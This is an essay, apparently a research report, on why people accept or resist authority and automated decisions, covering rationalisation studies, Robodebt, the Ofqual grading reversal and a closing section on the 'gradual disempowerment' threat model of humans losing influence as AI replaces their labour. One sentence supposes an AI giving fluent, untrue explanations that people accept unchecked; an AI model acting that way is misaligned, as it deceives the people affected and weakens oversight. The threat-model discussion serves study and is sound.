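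Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction or react against it depending on whether they think they can still avoid it. Studies of rationalisation had mostly dealt with things that had already happened or definitely would, while studies of reactance had mostly left people a way to avoid the restriction (Brehm's participants could have bought the record in a shop).

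One experiment tested this by telling 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. The others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. Some were told this would definitely happen, and the rest that it would happen only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the change was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did. Those who thought it might still fail viewed them less favourably, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often and so had more to lose.

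The students might have been reasoning rather than rationalising, since a law that nobody seems to oppose may well be a good one, and the mention of a vote hints that somebody objects. To test this, a second study had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, set in the United States for half of them and in India for the rest. If people were only drawing conclusions about the quality of the law, the country shouldn't have mattered, but only the American ban produced the effects. People said that using a phone in the car was less important to them when that ban was certain, and more important when officials might still reject it, even if the chance of rejection was quite small.

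The second study had eight groups of only about 32 people each, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The participants also only read about restrictions. Laurin and colleagues thought that some restrictions, even if certain, would be too sudden or too abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, such as a government announcing that the state would arrange all marriages from now on. They also thought that people's reactions depend on how certain a restriction seems, which may have little to do with how certain it is.

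They suggested that this might help explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, because people rationalise a regime that seems permanent and stop when they see similar regimes fall. Beetham argued that in Eastern Europe fear had kept people quiet, which doesn't require any change of opinion. Both explanations predict years of calm followed by a sudden collapse, so the collapse alone can't show which is right.

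### Before and after the start date

If people rationalise what they are certain will happen, they should do so more once a rule takes effect, because that is when it becomes hardest to ignore. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested this with three real events. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favourably than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, shortly before a new law banned it there. Those surveyed again after the law took effect gave lower estimates than they had the first time, as if the ban had never affected them much, while those surveyed again just before it took effect did not change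 their estimates.

The third study surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. They became more favourable to his presidency once it had begun, including those who had wanted somebody else to win and even those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The change seemed to come from how real the presidency felt to them.

The gap of only a few days is a strength of these studies. A bottle ban can't have cleaned up the city in that time, so its results can't explain why people liked it more. But the short gap also means the studies can't show whether the change lasts. And they measured how much people liked a policy or a president, not whether they thought it legitimate. An American who dreaded Trump's presidency the day before his inauguration could have been just as sure then as afterwards that he was entitled to take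 office.

*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) found stronger reactance before a measure took effect than afterwards, both in existing surveys of 49,674 people and in six experiments with 4,629. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands. The experiments asked people in Britain and Germany about measures such as compulsory vaccination and taxes on meat and alcohol. Half the participants considered a measure that was about to start, and the others imagined that it had been in place for a year.

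The researchers attribute this to a shift in attention. When a rule is still planned, people focus on the habits and comforts they will lose. Once it is in place, they think less about those losses and more about the benefits to society, such as cleaner air or fewer deaths. In line with this, people objected less to a planned measure when the researchers first stressed its benefits to society.

Laurin's explanation is less flattering, because in it people distort their opinions to make themselves feel better. The two explanations also predict different reactions to a bad policy. If people calm down because they start to notice the benefits, they should stay angry about a policy that has none. But if they calm down because they are stuck with the policy, its benefits should hardly matter. Laurin's explanation is the more worrying one for deference to AI, because it would apply equally to a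 system that ranked people badly.

The experiments by Granulo and colleagues don't fully separate accepting a rule because it is in place from accepting it because it works. Nobody in them lived under the new rule, so people can't have been responding to good results they had seen, but they might have assumed a rule that had lasted a year was working. In the surveys, people who had worked in smoke-free offices for a while did know what it was like, and many may have changed their minds for good reasons.

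Resistance doesn't always fade either. The *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* found that some British schemes to encourage walking and cycling gained support once they were in place, though not in every social group. There was little data from after the schemes began. When Chile banned plastic bags nationwide in 2019, many people publicly rejected the ban. *How do I carry all this now*, a study of that ban, attributes the resistance to how much else in people's routines depended on the bags. Shoppers without a bag had to rearrange the whole trip, which was a bigger change than filling a bottle at a tap in San Francisco.

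### Depending on whoever decides

Unlike a smoker on a patio, an applicant for emergency housing needs something that only the office can give her. System justification theory predicts that needing an authority makes people more inclined to think it legitimate.

Five studies in *More than fair* (van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost, 2011) support the idea that people come to accept an arrangement because it is already in place. In three surveys, in educational, political and legal settings, including a water shortage in California, people who depended more on an authority also trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it. Surveys can't show whether the dependence or the trust came first, but two experiments randomly assigned people to depend more or less on an authority. Those who depended on it more considered it more legitimate and were more willing to go along with further requests. They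 also judged what they had received to be better, although both groups had received the same thing.

A follow-up paper, *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015), found that American employees who depended more on their job for money thought their supervisor more legitimate. The researchers then made some participants feel powerless and gave them competing explanations of social inequalities. One task concerned women earning 17 per cent less than men (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015). Those who felt powerless were more likely than those who felt powerful to choose an explanation that justified the gap, such as women's decisions to leave work. In the final study, people who had experienced powerlessness also saw government authorities as more legitimate than a comparison group did.

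The evidence against the prediction is at least as good as the evidence for it. In *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019) gave 2,677 people, mostly students, in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia one of 16 versions of a story about a flood. In half the versions, the reader's family had a damaged home and limited access to food, so it badly needed the government's help. In the others, the family had lost only its weekend car. The stories also varied in whether the victims had a say, whether the government gave aid to everyone who needed it, and whether the reader's own family got any.

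Their measure of legitimacy suits this question unusually well because they based it on Beetham's three dimensions. Participants rated whether the government had the right to take such decisions, whether they would trust it, and whether they would respect the decision or protest. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the story varied | Legitimacy when present | Legitimacy when absent | Difference |
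|---|---|---|---|
| Aid went to everyone in need | 4.31 | 3.41 | +0.90 |
| Victims could give their views | 4.17 | 3.55 | +0.62 |
| The reader's family got aid | 4.08 | 3.63 | +0.45 |
| The family depended on the government | 3.74 | 3.97 | −0.23 |

Dependence lowered perceived legitimacy in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia and made no clear difference in France and Poland. The drop occurred only among people whose families received no aid, and dependence had no effect among those who received it. If this experiment is a guide, the applicant at number thirty, who needs a flat and isn't getting one, should see the office as less legitimate because she depends on it.

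The experiment may not be a good guide to real dependence, because imagining a flood for five minutes is very different from depending on an office for months. Mazepus and van Leeuwen also point out that some participants may have expected an insurance company to replace the car, and so had less reason to blame the government for not paying. They suspect that the effect of dependence either doesn't exist or is limited to North America, where most of the supporting studies took place.

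Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, found evidence against a related prediction, that people at the bottom of society see it as more legitimate than people at the top do. They asked 12,788 people in 30 countries to place themselves on a ladder of social status, then measured their trust in government, their confidence in institutions and how fair they thought society was. People on the top rung rated the system as more legitimate than people on the bottom rung, by about 15 per cent of the scale. The difference was in the same direction in every country, and none of the circumstances the team tested, such as high inequality or low self-esteem, reversed it.

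Low status isn't the same as dependence, since a poor farmer may need less from the state than a well-paid contractor who lives off it. But another result from Brandt and colleagues bears directly on rationalisation. If people rationalise what they can't change, those who expect differences in power and status to last should find them easier to accept. Instead, they considered the system *less* legitimate, including when their own status was low. People who believed that it's possible to move up considered it more legitimate. The two questions about permanence were a rather poor measure, and seeing the system as illegitimate may lead people to expect permanence, since someone who thinks society is rigged might conclude that it will never change. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that permanence alone brings approval.

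*A sense of power and system justification* (Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues, 2019), a smaller Japanese project, re-examined the 2015 work and found that feeling powerful, like feeling powerless, was associated with justifying the system.

I think dependence can make people think better of an authority that treats them tolerably, and probably makes them think worse of one that turns them away. If so, it would hurt the reputation of an office that has to turn most people away. It would be more likely to help the reputation of chatbot makers, whose users depend on them more each year and usually get what they asked for.

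### Legitimacy without a judgment

Rationalising an arrangement takes some mental work, since a person has to notice it, dislike it and then persuade herself to accept it. Many people may never notice it. The management scholar Leigh Tost proposed in 2011 that people judge legitimacy in two modes. In the evaluative mode, they ask questions such as whether the thing is fair or serves them. In the passive mode, they save effort by assuming that something is legitimate if it looks the way such things normally look, or by taking their cue from what others seem to think. They return to the evaluative mode only if something jolts them into it.

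A letter with the city's crest and a caseworker's signature looks the way people expect a letter from a housing office to look. On Tost's account, most applicants would assume that the procedure behind it was legitimate without forming an opinion of it, so acceptance could be widespread but very shallow.

*Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of this theory with two experiments in Germany. Participants read a newspaper article about an organisation doing a public job, then rated how appropriate they thought the organisation was. The articles varied in whether the organisation was the city administration or a private company, whether a network of experts approved of it, and whether local citizens did.

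In the first experiment, 663 people read about a public consultation. Approval from experts, rather than criticism, raised ratings by 0.49 points out of 7, and approval from citizens raised them by 0.24. In the second, 1,203 people read about a centre for COVID-19 tests and vaccinations, and some articles said that nothing was known yet about what others thought. Compared with people who had no information about others' views, those who learned only that citizens approved gave ratings 0.52 points higher, and those who learned only that citizens disapproved gave ratings 0.39 points lower. When citizens approved but experts were critical, ratings fell by 0.50. A private company was rated lower than the city for doing the same job, by 0.23 points in the first experiment and about 0.7 in the second.

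So other people's apparent approval shifts a person's own judgment, but only modestly. These figures may be slightly off because the researchers removed about a fifth of each sample for giving statistically odd answers. They also predicted, based on Tost, that people would rely more on others' opinions when the organisation was an unexpected one, such as a private company running a consultation, but people did not.

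The size of the city's advantage matters for AI because an identical ranking would probably seem more appropriate coming from the housing office than from a software firm, and the office keeps that advantage if it keeps its own name on the letters. Other people's approval could add to it. Thaler and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which people in a hierarchical organisation made fewer joint attempts to change a practice that seemed to have general support. If each resident takes the others' silence for support, nobody complains, and the silence continues. But participants in the experiments were told explicitly that citizens approved, so the experiments didn't test whether people take silence for approval.

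### Built into the day

An arrangement can also become hard to remove even if nobody's opinion of it changes. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that companies such as Amazon and Google have political power because so many people organise their daily lives around them. Politicians hesitate to regulate a service that voters would miss, and the companies can count on their customers' tacit support. The companies can lose that support when an issue makes people think as citizens rather than customers.

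The Chilean bag ban shows the same effect. Shops had been giving out plastic bags for decades, presumably without anyone voting on it, and when the government tried to stop this, people treated the ban as an attack on their freedom. Reactance therefore tends to protect whatever people are used to. An AI ranking introduced without announcement might provoke no reactance, but a later decision to abolish it could provoke a great deal. Without the ranking, the housing office's seven remaining caseworkers would have to go back to reading every file, and applicants would wait longer. Both groups might sincerely defend the software to avoid the extra work or the longer wait, without needing to believe that a model has any right to decide who gets a flat.

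### Does any of this apply to AI?

Nearly all the rules in the studies of restrictions had a known start date, and people knew what they could no longer do after it. The housing office's ranking took over gradually, with no start date.

Whether people notice a change may matter a great deal, because both theories depend on it. Reactance requires a person to think she has a freedom and see it under threat, and rationalisation requires her to feel stuck with something she would rather not have. An applicant who doesn't know that a model ranked her has neither experience. A gradual, unnoticed change might therefore produce neither resistance nor growing approval, only the passive assumption that everything is as it was. People could quickly drop that assumption if a newspaper reported the change.

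The caseworkers differ because they noticed the form, even if they missed what the sorting meant. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* cites several studies in which requiring people to use an information system provoked reactance and worsened their attitudes to it. Caseworkers who resented the form in its first month might accept it later, as people did with smoking bans, or they might leave. Their replacements would never have worked without the score, so they would have no lost freedom to resent. The only theory relevant to them, and to anyone who first applies in year four, is system justification, which says that people favour whatever exists, but it also has the most evidence against it.

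The rules in these studies also differ from the ranking in a way that seems to me just as important. Elected governments had made most of them, and Trump had won an election. People may have come to accept what was in place partly because somebody had authorised it, as the losing side in a vote accepts the result. None of the studies compares a rule that a legislature passed with the same rule when it had simply appeared, so they can't show that people would come to accept an authority that nobody chose.

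Experience with AI products so far gives the theory little support. If being in place were enough, Americans should have come to trust AI more as it spread through their work and phones. Use did rise, but trust in the leading brands has fallen since late 2025. AI may change too often for people to get used to it. A smoking ban takes effect once, whereas companies announce new models every few months, so people may still be in the phase before the start date, when they think mostly about what they will lose. They can also still imagine stopping AI, which should sustain reactance if Laurin and colleagues are right. By the same reasoning, telling people AI is inevitable could make them like it more, provided they believe it. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

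### A study that could settle it

A good test would vary how an AI came to be in charge and keep everything else the same. Researchers could hire people for eight weeks of online work in which some shifts pay better than others and someone has to decide each week who gets the better ones. To hold performance fixed, every group's shifts would come from the same written scoring rule, which either a manager or an AI system could honestly apply.

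In one group, a manager would apply the rule throughout. In a second, the researchers would announce that an AI would take over in week three. In a third, the AI would start as the manager's adviser and take over in small steps, each disclosed in the weekly notices. In a fourth, the AI would apply the rule from the first day. Every week the workers would rate how fair the allocation was and whether the organisation was entitled to decide it this way. The researchers would also count complaints and resignations.

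If Laurin is right about start dates, approval in the second group should dip after the announcement and jump in week three. If familiarity alone is enough, approval should rise slowly in the third and fourth groups too. If creeping change produces only passive acceptance, ratings in the third group should stay flat until the next step, when the researchers tell everyone who had been deciding and since when. A sharp fall at that point would mean that ratings had held steady because people didn't know this.

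The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those on rationalisation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

people in each, or nearly 1,600 altogether, plus extra to allow for people dropping out. Eight weeks is also much shorter than four years. A city that planned to install such a system in dozens of offices could learn more by choosing at random which offices got it first, though it would have to tell applicants about the model, and so could not study the ones who don't know.

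Finally, the workers would vote on whether a manager or the AI should allocate the shifts for two more weeks, and the researchers would carry out the result. The vote would be secret and pay would stay the same either way, so workers who had merely put up with the AI could vote to get rid of it without penalty.

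## Which automated decisions did people resist, and what set the resistance off?

Governments have let automated systems make important decisions about large numbers of people, and some of those people resisted. England withdrew an exam-grading algorithm within four days in 2020, while Australia kept an unlawful debt-recovery system running for more than four years. The Australian system did far more damage, so the amount of harm can't explain why England withdrew its system so much sooner.

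### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. He directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to base grades on teachers' assessments but limit grade inflation. Teachers submitted grades and ranked their students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, largely according to the school's past results. A very able student at a school that rarely got top grades could therefore miss out on one.

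Students received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The Guardian reported that the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of about 700,000 teacher assessments and raised only 2.2 per cent. Students protested outside the education department, and one began a legal challenge. Scotland had just abandoned a similar model, so the students knew a government could back down. On 17 August Ofqual announced that it would use the teachers' grades after all.

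Camden reports in *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable* that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chair, Taylor, disagreed, writing in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that the approach had lost public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable.

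This system was deliberately chosen. An elected minister had ordered it, and Ofqual had consulted the public, receiving over 12,000 responses according to the Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020). Taylor says that 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the aims of the statistical adjustment, and that all the teaching unions supported the approach. But agreeing with the aims did not mean approving the resulting grades. Ofqual refused to publish the full model before results day, although Parliament's education committee had asked it to. In *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, the committee's chair, Halfon (2020), complained that Ofqual had privately doubted whether the system could be fair to individuals and had not told the committee. The final model's predictions were only around 60 per cent accurate.

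Taylor concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair overall but change their minds very quickly when it affects them individually. If he is right, experiments that ask people about strangers' cases could badly understate resistance.

The results were generous by the standards of earlier years. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows that 27.6 per cent of final grades in England were A or A*, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019, but teachers had proposed 37.7 per cent. Students had a good idea of what their teachers expected, because universities make offers based on predicted grades. Unlike the applicant at number thirty, they could therefore compare the model's decision with a human one.

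### Robodebt

Australia's welfare system pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government looked for overpayments by spreading people's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. If her employer had reported the income as covering the whole year, the calculation would assign her A$1,000 in each of its 26 fortnights, including those in which she had truthfully declared nothing. Unless she could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, the government would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

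A Cabinet committee approved this scheme, which became known as Robodebt, on 25 March 2015. Government lawyers had already warned that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to ministers didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal. Like the councillors who approved the housing office's software, the ministers relied on a document that left out the most important part, so neither group's approval amounted to authorisation.

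Under the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement with the victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

Newspapers and social media were full of stories about wrong debts by December 2016, about three months after Robodebt's full launch, according to the royal commission's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. The government was sending 20,000 letters a week by then. At that rate, it would have needed 14 weeks to send as many letters as the number of A-level grades England lowered in one morning, but the letters still caused an outcry. The government took almost three more years to give in.

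One reason is that people couldn't see what had gone wrong. The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debts, and officials had left the compliance division's phone number off the first letters to force people online. Many recipients also felt ashamed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records the hurt of people wrongly branded "welfare cheats", and says that many were poorly equipped to challenge a debt.

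People who did challenge a debt could win without helping anyone else. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debt in each case and carried on averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that they would have become public if the department had appealed.

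Official oversight missed the problem with Robodebt and made the scheme look more legitimate than it would have with no oversight. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme's rules met the legal requirements. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited this report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

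Lawyers finally stopped Robodebt. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a client of a public legal aid service, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government cancelled the debt before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) describes this as gaming the case. A second client, Deanna Amato, then brought her own case. In September the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, and shortly afterwards it conceded Amato's case.

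A private law firm began a class action the same day on a no-win, no-fee basis. The Federal Court doubted that anyone could have brought the action otherwise. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$548.5 million for compensation and costs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it from those who weren't entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the applications with high scores. For part of that time the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also read the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

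Parents who received a demand often thought they must have made a mistake on a form. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed a pattern because many affected parents used the same childminding agency, which her husband ran. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. Two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

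In this scandal, the algorithm helped choose whom officials investigated, but officials demanded the repayments and judges upheld the demands. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the repayments would have been just as harsh.

### Why England's reversal came so fast

| | England's exam grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The education secretary, after a consultation on its aims | A Cabinet committee, from papers that omitted averaging | Parliament passed the benefits law; the tax authority adopted the risk model |
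| How the harm arrived | About 280,000 lowered grades in one morning | Up to 20,000 or so letters a week | Separate demands over many years |
| What people could see | A grade below their teacher's prediction | A debt without a calculation | A demand, but no risk score |
| Time to reversal | Four days | Over four years from the first trials | Six years from the model's introduction to the court's change of mind |
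| Who organised | Students and their families, with lawyers' help | Volunteers, welfare groups and lawyers | Parents, a lawyer, two MPs and journalists |

These cases suggest that people can force a quick reversal when a decision harms many of them at once, they can see the harm, and they know whom to blame. Students opened their results on the same morning, compared them with their friends' and knew that Ofqual was responsible. If people join a protest only once enough others have, it also helps that everyone has a reason to be angry on the same day. People who each get a letter separately have to find one another before they can protest together.

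Authorisation seems to have made little difference to how quickly the systems fell. The exam model had the clearest public mandate of the three and fell fastest.

But England's reversal was unusually easy. The teachers' grades were already on file, whereas ending Robodebt properly meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars and admitting that the debts were unlawful. The public sympathised with the students, who came from every social class and were about to lose university places, while Australian ministers had spent years telling the public that people on benefits were cheating. The students could still change the outcome, and people tend to rationalise a loss only once they feel stuck with it.

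Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. They are also a biased sample, because a system usually gets an official inquiry only after somebody has exposed it. Other systems like Robodebt may have gone unnoticed.

Robodebt's simplicity also helped its critics. A welfare group could explain in a sentence that the rule wrongly assumed people earn the same amount every fortnight, and anyone with payslips could check. Today's AI models don't have a rule that a critic can refute so easily. An AI model could also give every recipient a fluent explanation of their debt, and many might accept it without checking whether it was true.

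### Systems that met little resistance

In a normal year, the same exam system uses statistics and expert judgment to help decide how many marks a student needs for each grade, with little resistance. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* says that these methods may not be well understood, but that people have confidence in them because they are well established. This looks like acceptance through familiarity, but students in a normal year have sat an exam, which may matter much more to them than the method's age.

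Credit scoring affects far more people than Robodebt did, but errors in credit reports caused nothing like the Australian outcry. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission checked the credit reports of 1,001 consumers and found that 5 per cent had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. If the same was true of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, about 10 million people had such errors, 23 times as many as received an unlawful Robodebt.

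Americans had objected earlier, though. Complaints about secret files led Congress to pass the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, which gave people the right to learn what was in their files and dispute mistakes. Later legislation required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. People may have objected less since then partly because they won those rights. Some have probably just acquiesced, because someone who needs a mortgage can't easily avoid being scored. Like the Australian tribunal, the dispute process also turns a fault in the system into millions of separate complaints.

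Many people didn't notice that online content was being ranked. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 paper, more than half did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Some had thought that friends whose posts had disappeared were avoiding them. But people do notice a sudden change. When Instagram announced in 2016 that it would stop showing posts in date order, hundreds of thousands signed a petition against it. The company went ahead, and most users stayed.

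Canada's visa system combines hidden automation with a lack of alternatives. Software sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility, while human officers make every refusal. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. Refused applicants mostly didn't dispute that the decision was legitimate. They asked one another how much money to show in their bank accounts or whether a visa from another country would help, and rarely mentioned algorithms.

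This doesn't show that applicants approved of the system. One wanted her parents with her when her baby was born, but worried that another refusal would hurt her parents' chances later. People in her position have a good reason to work out how to get a visa instead of attacking the system. The evidence is also thin. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts, or roughly 160, were clearly about these visas, and people who ask Reddit for advice on applying have presumably decided to keep trying.

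The systems that met little resistance did so for different reasons. Facebook's users often didn't notice that their feeds were ranked, and borrowers and visa applicants had no alternative. Only the students' response to exam grade boundaries looks much like real acceptance, and even they had a chance to show what they could do.

### An AI minister in Albania

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicly presented Diella, until then an AI assistant on the government's website, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and make them free of corruption.

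Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human still answered for it. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional, since Albania's constitution assumes that ministers are people. When the government played a video speech by Diella in parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and threw things. Critics also asked who would check its decisions and who could manipulate it. Those questions became more pressing in December, when prosecutors investigating alleged bid-rigging had the head of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest.

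The protest came before Diella was known to have harmed anybody. Everyone had learned of the appointment at the same time and knew Rama was behind it. But his opponents had been accusing his government of corruption for years and might have protested against any minister he chose, so the protest is poor evidence of how Albanians feel about being governed by AI.

Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further, at least formally, in October 2025, when it announced that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. A single vote is easy to count and outvote, but an adviser's influence is harder to measure. Rama has also promised each of his party's 83 members of parliament an AI assistant to follow debates and suggest responses. If the members come to rely on those suggestions, the assistants could influence more decisions than Diella does without being appointed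 to any position.

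## Under what conditions could people lose influence without resisting?

In the first year, the housing office's twelve caseworkers could have stopped the ranking by refusing to use it, because the office had nobody else to read the files. Seven caseworkers who approve rankings in batches have much less power. If the council later lets the software send the letters itself, the staff's refusal will have almost no effect on the office.

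*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. This could happen without any AI system disobeying its instructions and without anybody planning it.

### Why institutions serve people

The first of the argument's six claims is that economies, states and cultures now broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.

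People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems can't run without their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. About 60 per cent of America's GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because they work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Ideas survive only if people believe them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined every community that held it would tend to die out.

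The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken once AI does the work. A strike can't hurt a company that employs nobody. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies can let its schools decline without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens.

Fourth, these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

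The fifth claim is a reply to the objection that one system could correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state makes up for the lost wages by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would lose political power, because they would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer depend on them for tax revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if all these systems drift in the same direction, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and could eventually struggle even to feed themselves. They expect competition to push everyone that way, because a company that has people check each decision loses customers to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

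This argument rests on history and incentives rather than measurements. The hardest part to assess is how much people's influence depends on their labour. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments avoid annoying them because they vote. So voting can protect people whose work the state doesn't need. A defender could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else's work, and that nobody knows how much influence a vote would give people if that changed.

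People can rely on AI without being disempowered by it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference as harmless unless it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and having no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a city that relies on a ranking model is not permanently disempowered if it could drop the model next year.

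### Four reasons for quiet

If people lost influence in this way and nobody stopped it, they might have approved, failed to notice, objected but been unable to coordinate, or resisted and lost. In the last case, someone who saw only the result might think nobody had resisted.

Of the reasons people might not resist, only approval counts as perceived legitimacy. An applicant who doesn't know that a model now ranks applicants may well believe that the office ranks people rightfully, but she is approving of caseworkers who no longer do the ranking. These reasons also call for different remedies. Publishing the facts would help people who hadn't noticed, and a union or a class action would help people who couldn't coordinate. Neither would do much for people the institution can safely ignore.

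Power can produce approval. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes criticised colleagues who looked for power only where people were in conflict. He argued that the powerful can also shape what other people want, so that no conflict occurs. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes him as saying that the most effective use of power is "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place". The conflict is then latent, meaning that people's real interests clash with those of the powerful, but they don't see it.

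This idea lets any observer who dislikes what people want claim that somebody made them want it. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when the power over them weakens. If residents kept choosing the model after the office offered them a caseworker with no extra wait, it would be hard to argue that their approval came only from the office's power.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit predicts that ideologies presenting the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI's risks. These ideologies don't seem to have spread far yet. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world who should make their community's decisions, fewer than 4 per cent chose an AI.

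The economist Timur Kuran described the reverse situation, in which people want change but hide it. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. Each person who does it makes the opposition look weaker, which gives others more reason to do the same. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly bigger can then bring down a government that had seemed unshakeable. Kuran used this theory in *Now out of Never* to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. Beetham pointed to the fear of Soviet invasion, and Kuran adds that East Europeans also misled one another about how many of them wanted change.

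Americans don't seem to be hiding their opinion of AI, since many tell pollsters they distrust it. Kuran's theory fits workplaces better. A caseworker who criticises the ranking might look slow or afraid of technology, so she says nothing. If the other six do the same, each of the seven may think she is the only one with doubts, and their manager may think the staff are happy.

### A hundred people in a square

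Knowing everyone's opinions isn't enough to predict whether people will act. Granovetter (1978) explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using the example of a possible riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to join before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window alone, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others are rioting.

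Suppose a hundred people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and the rest follow in turn until all one hundred are rioting.

If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

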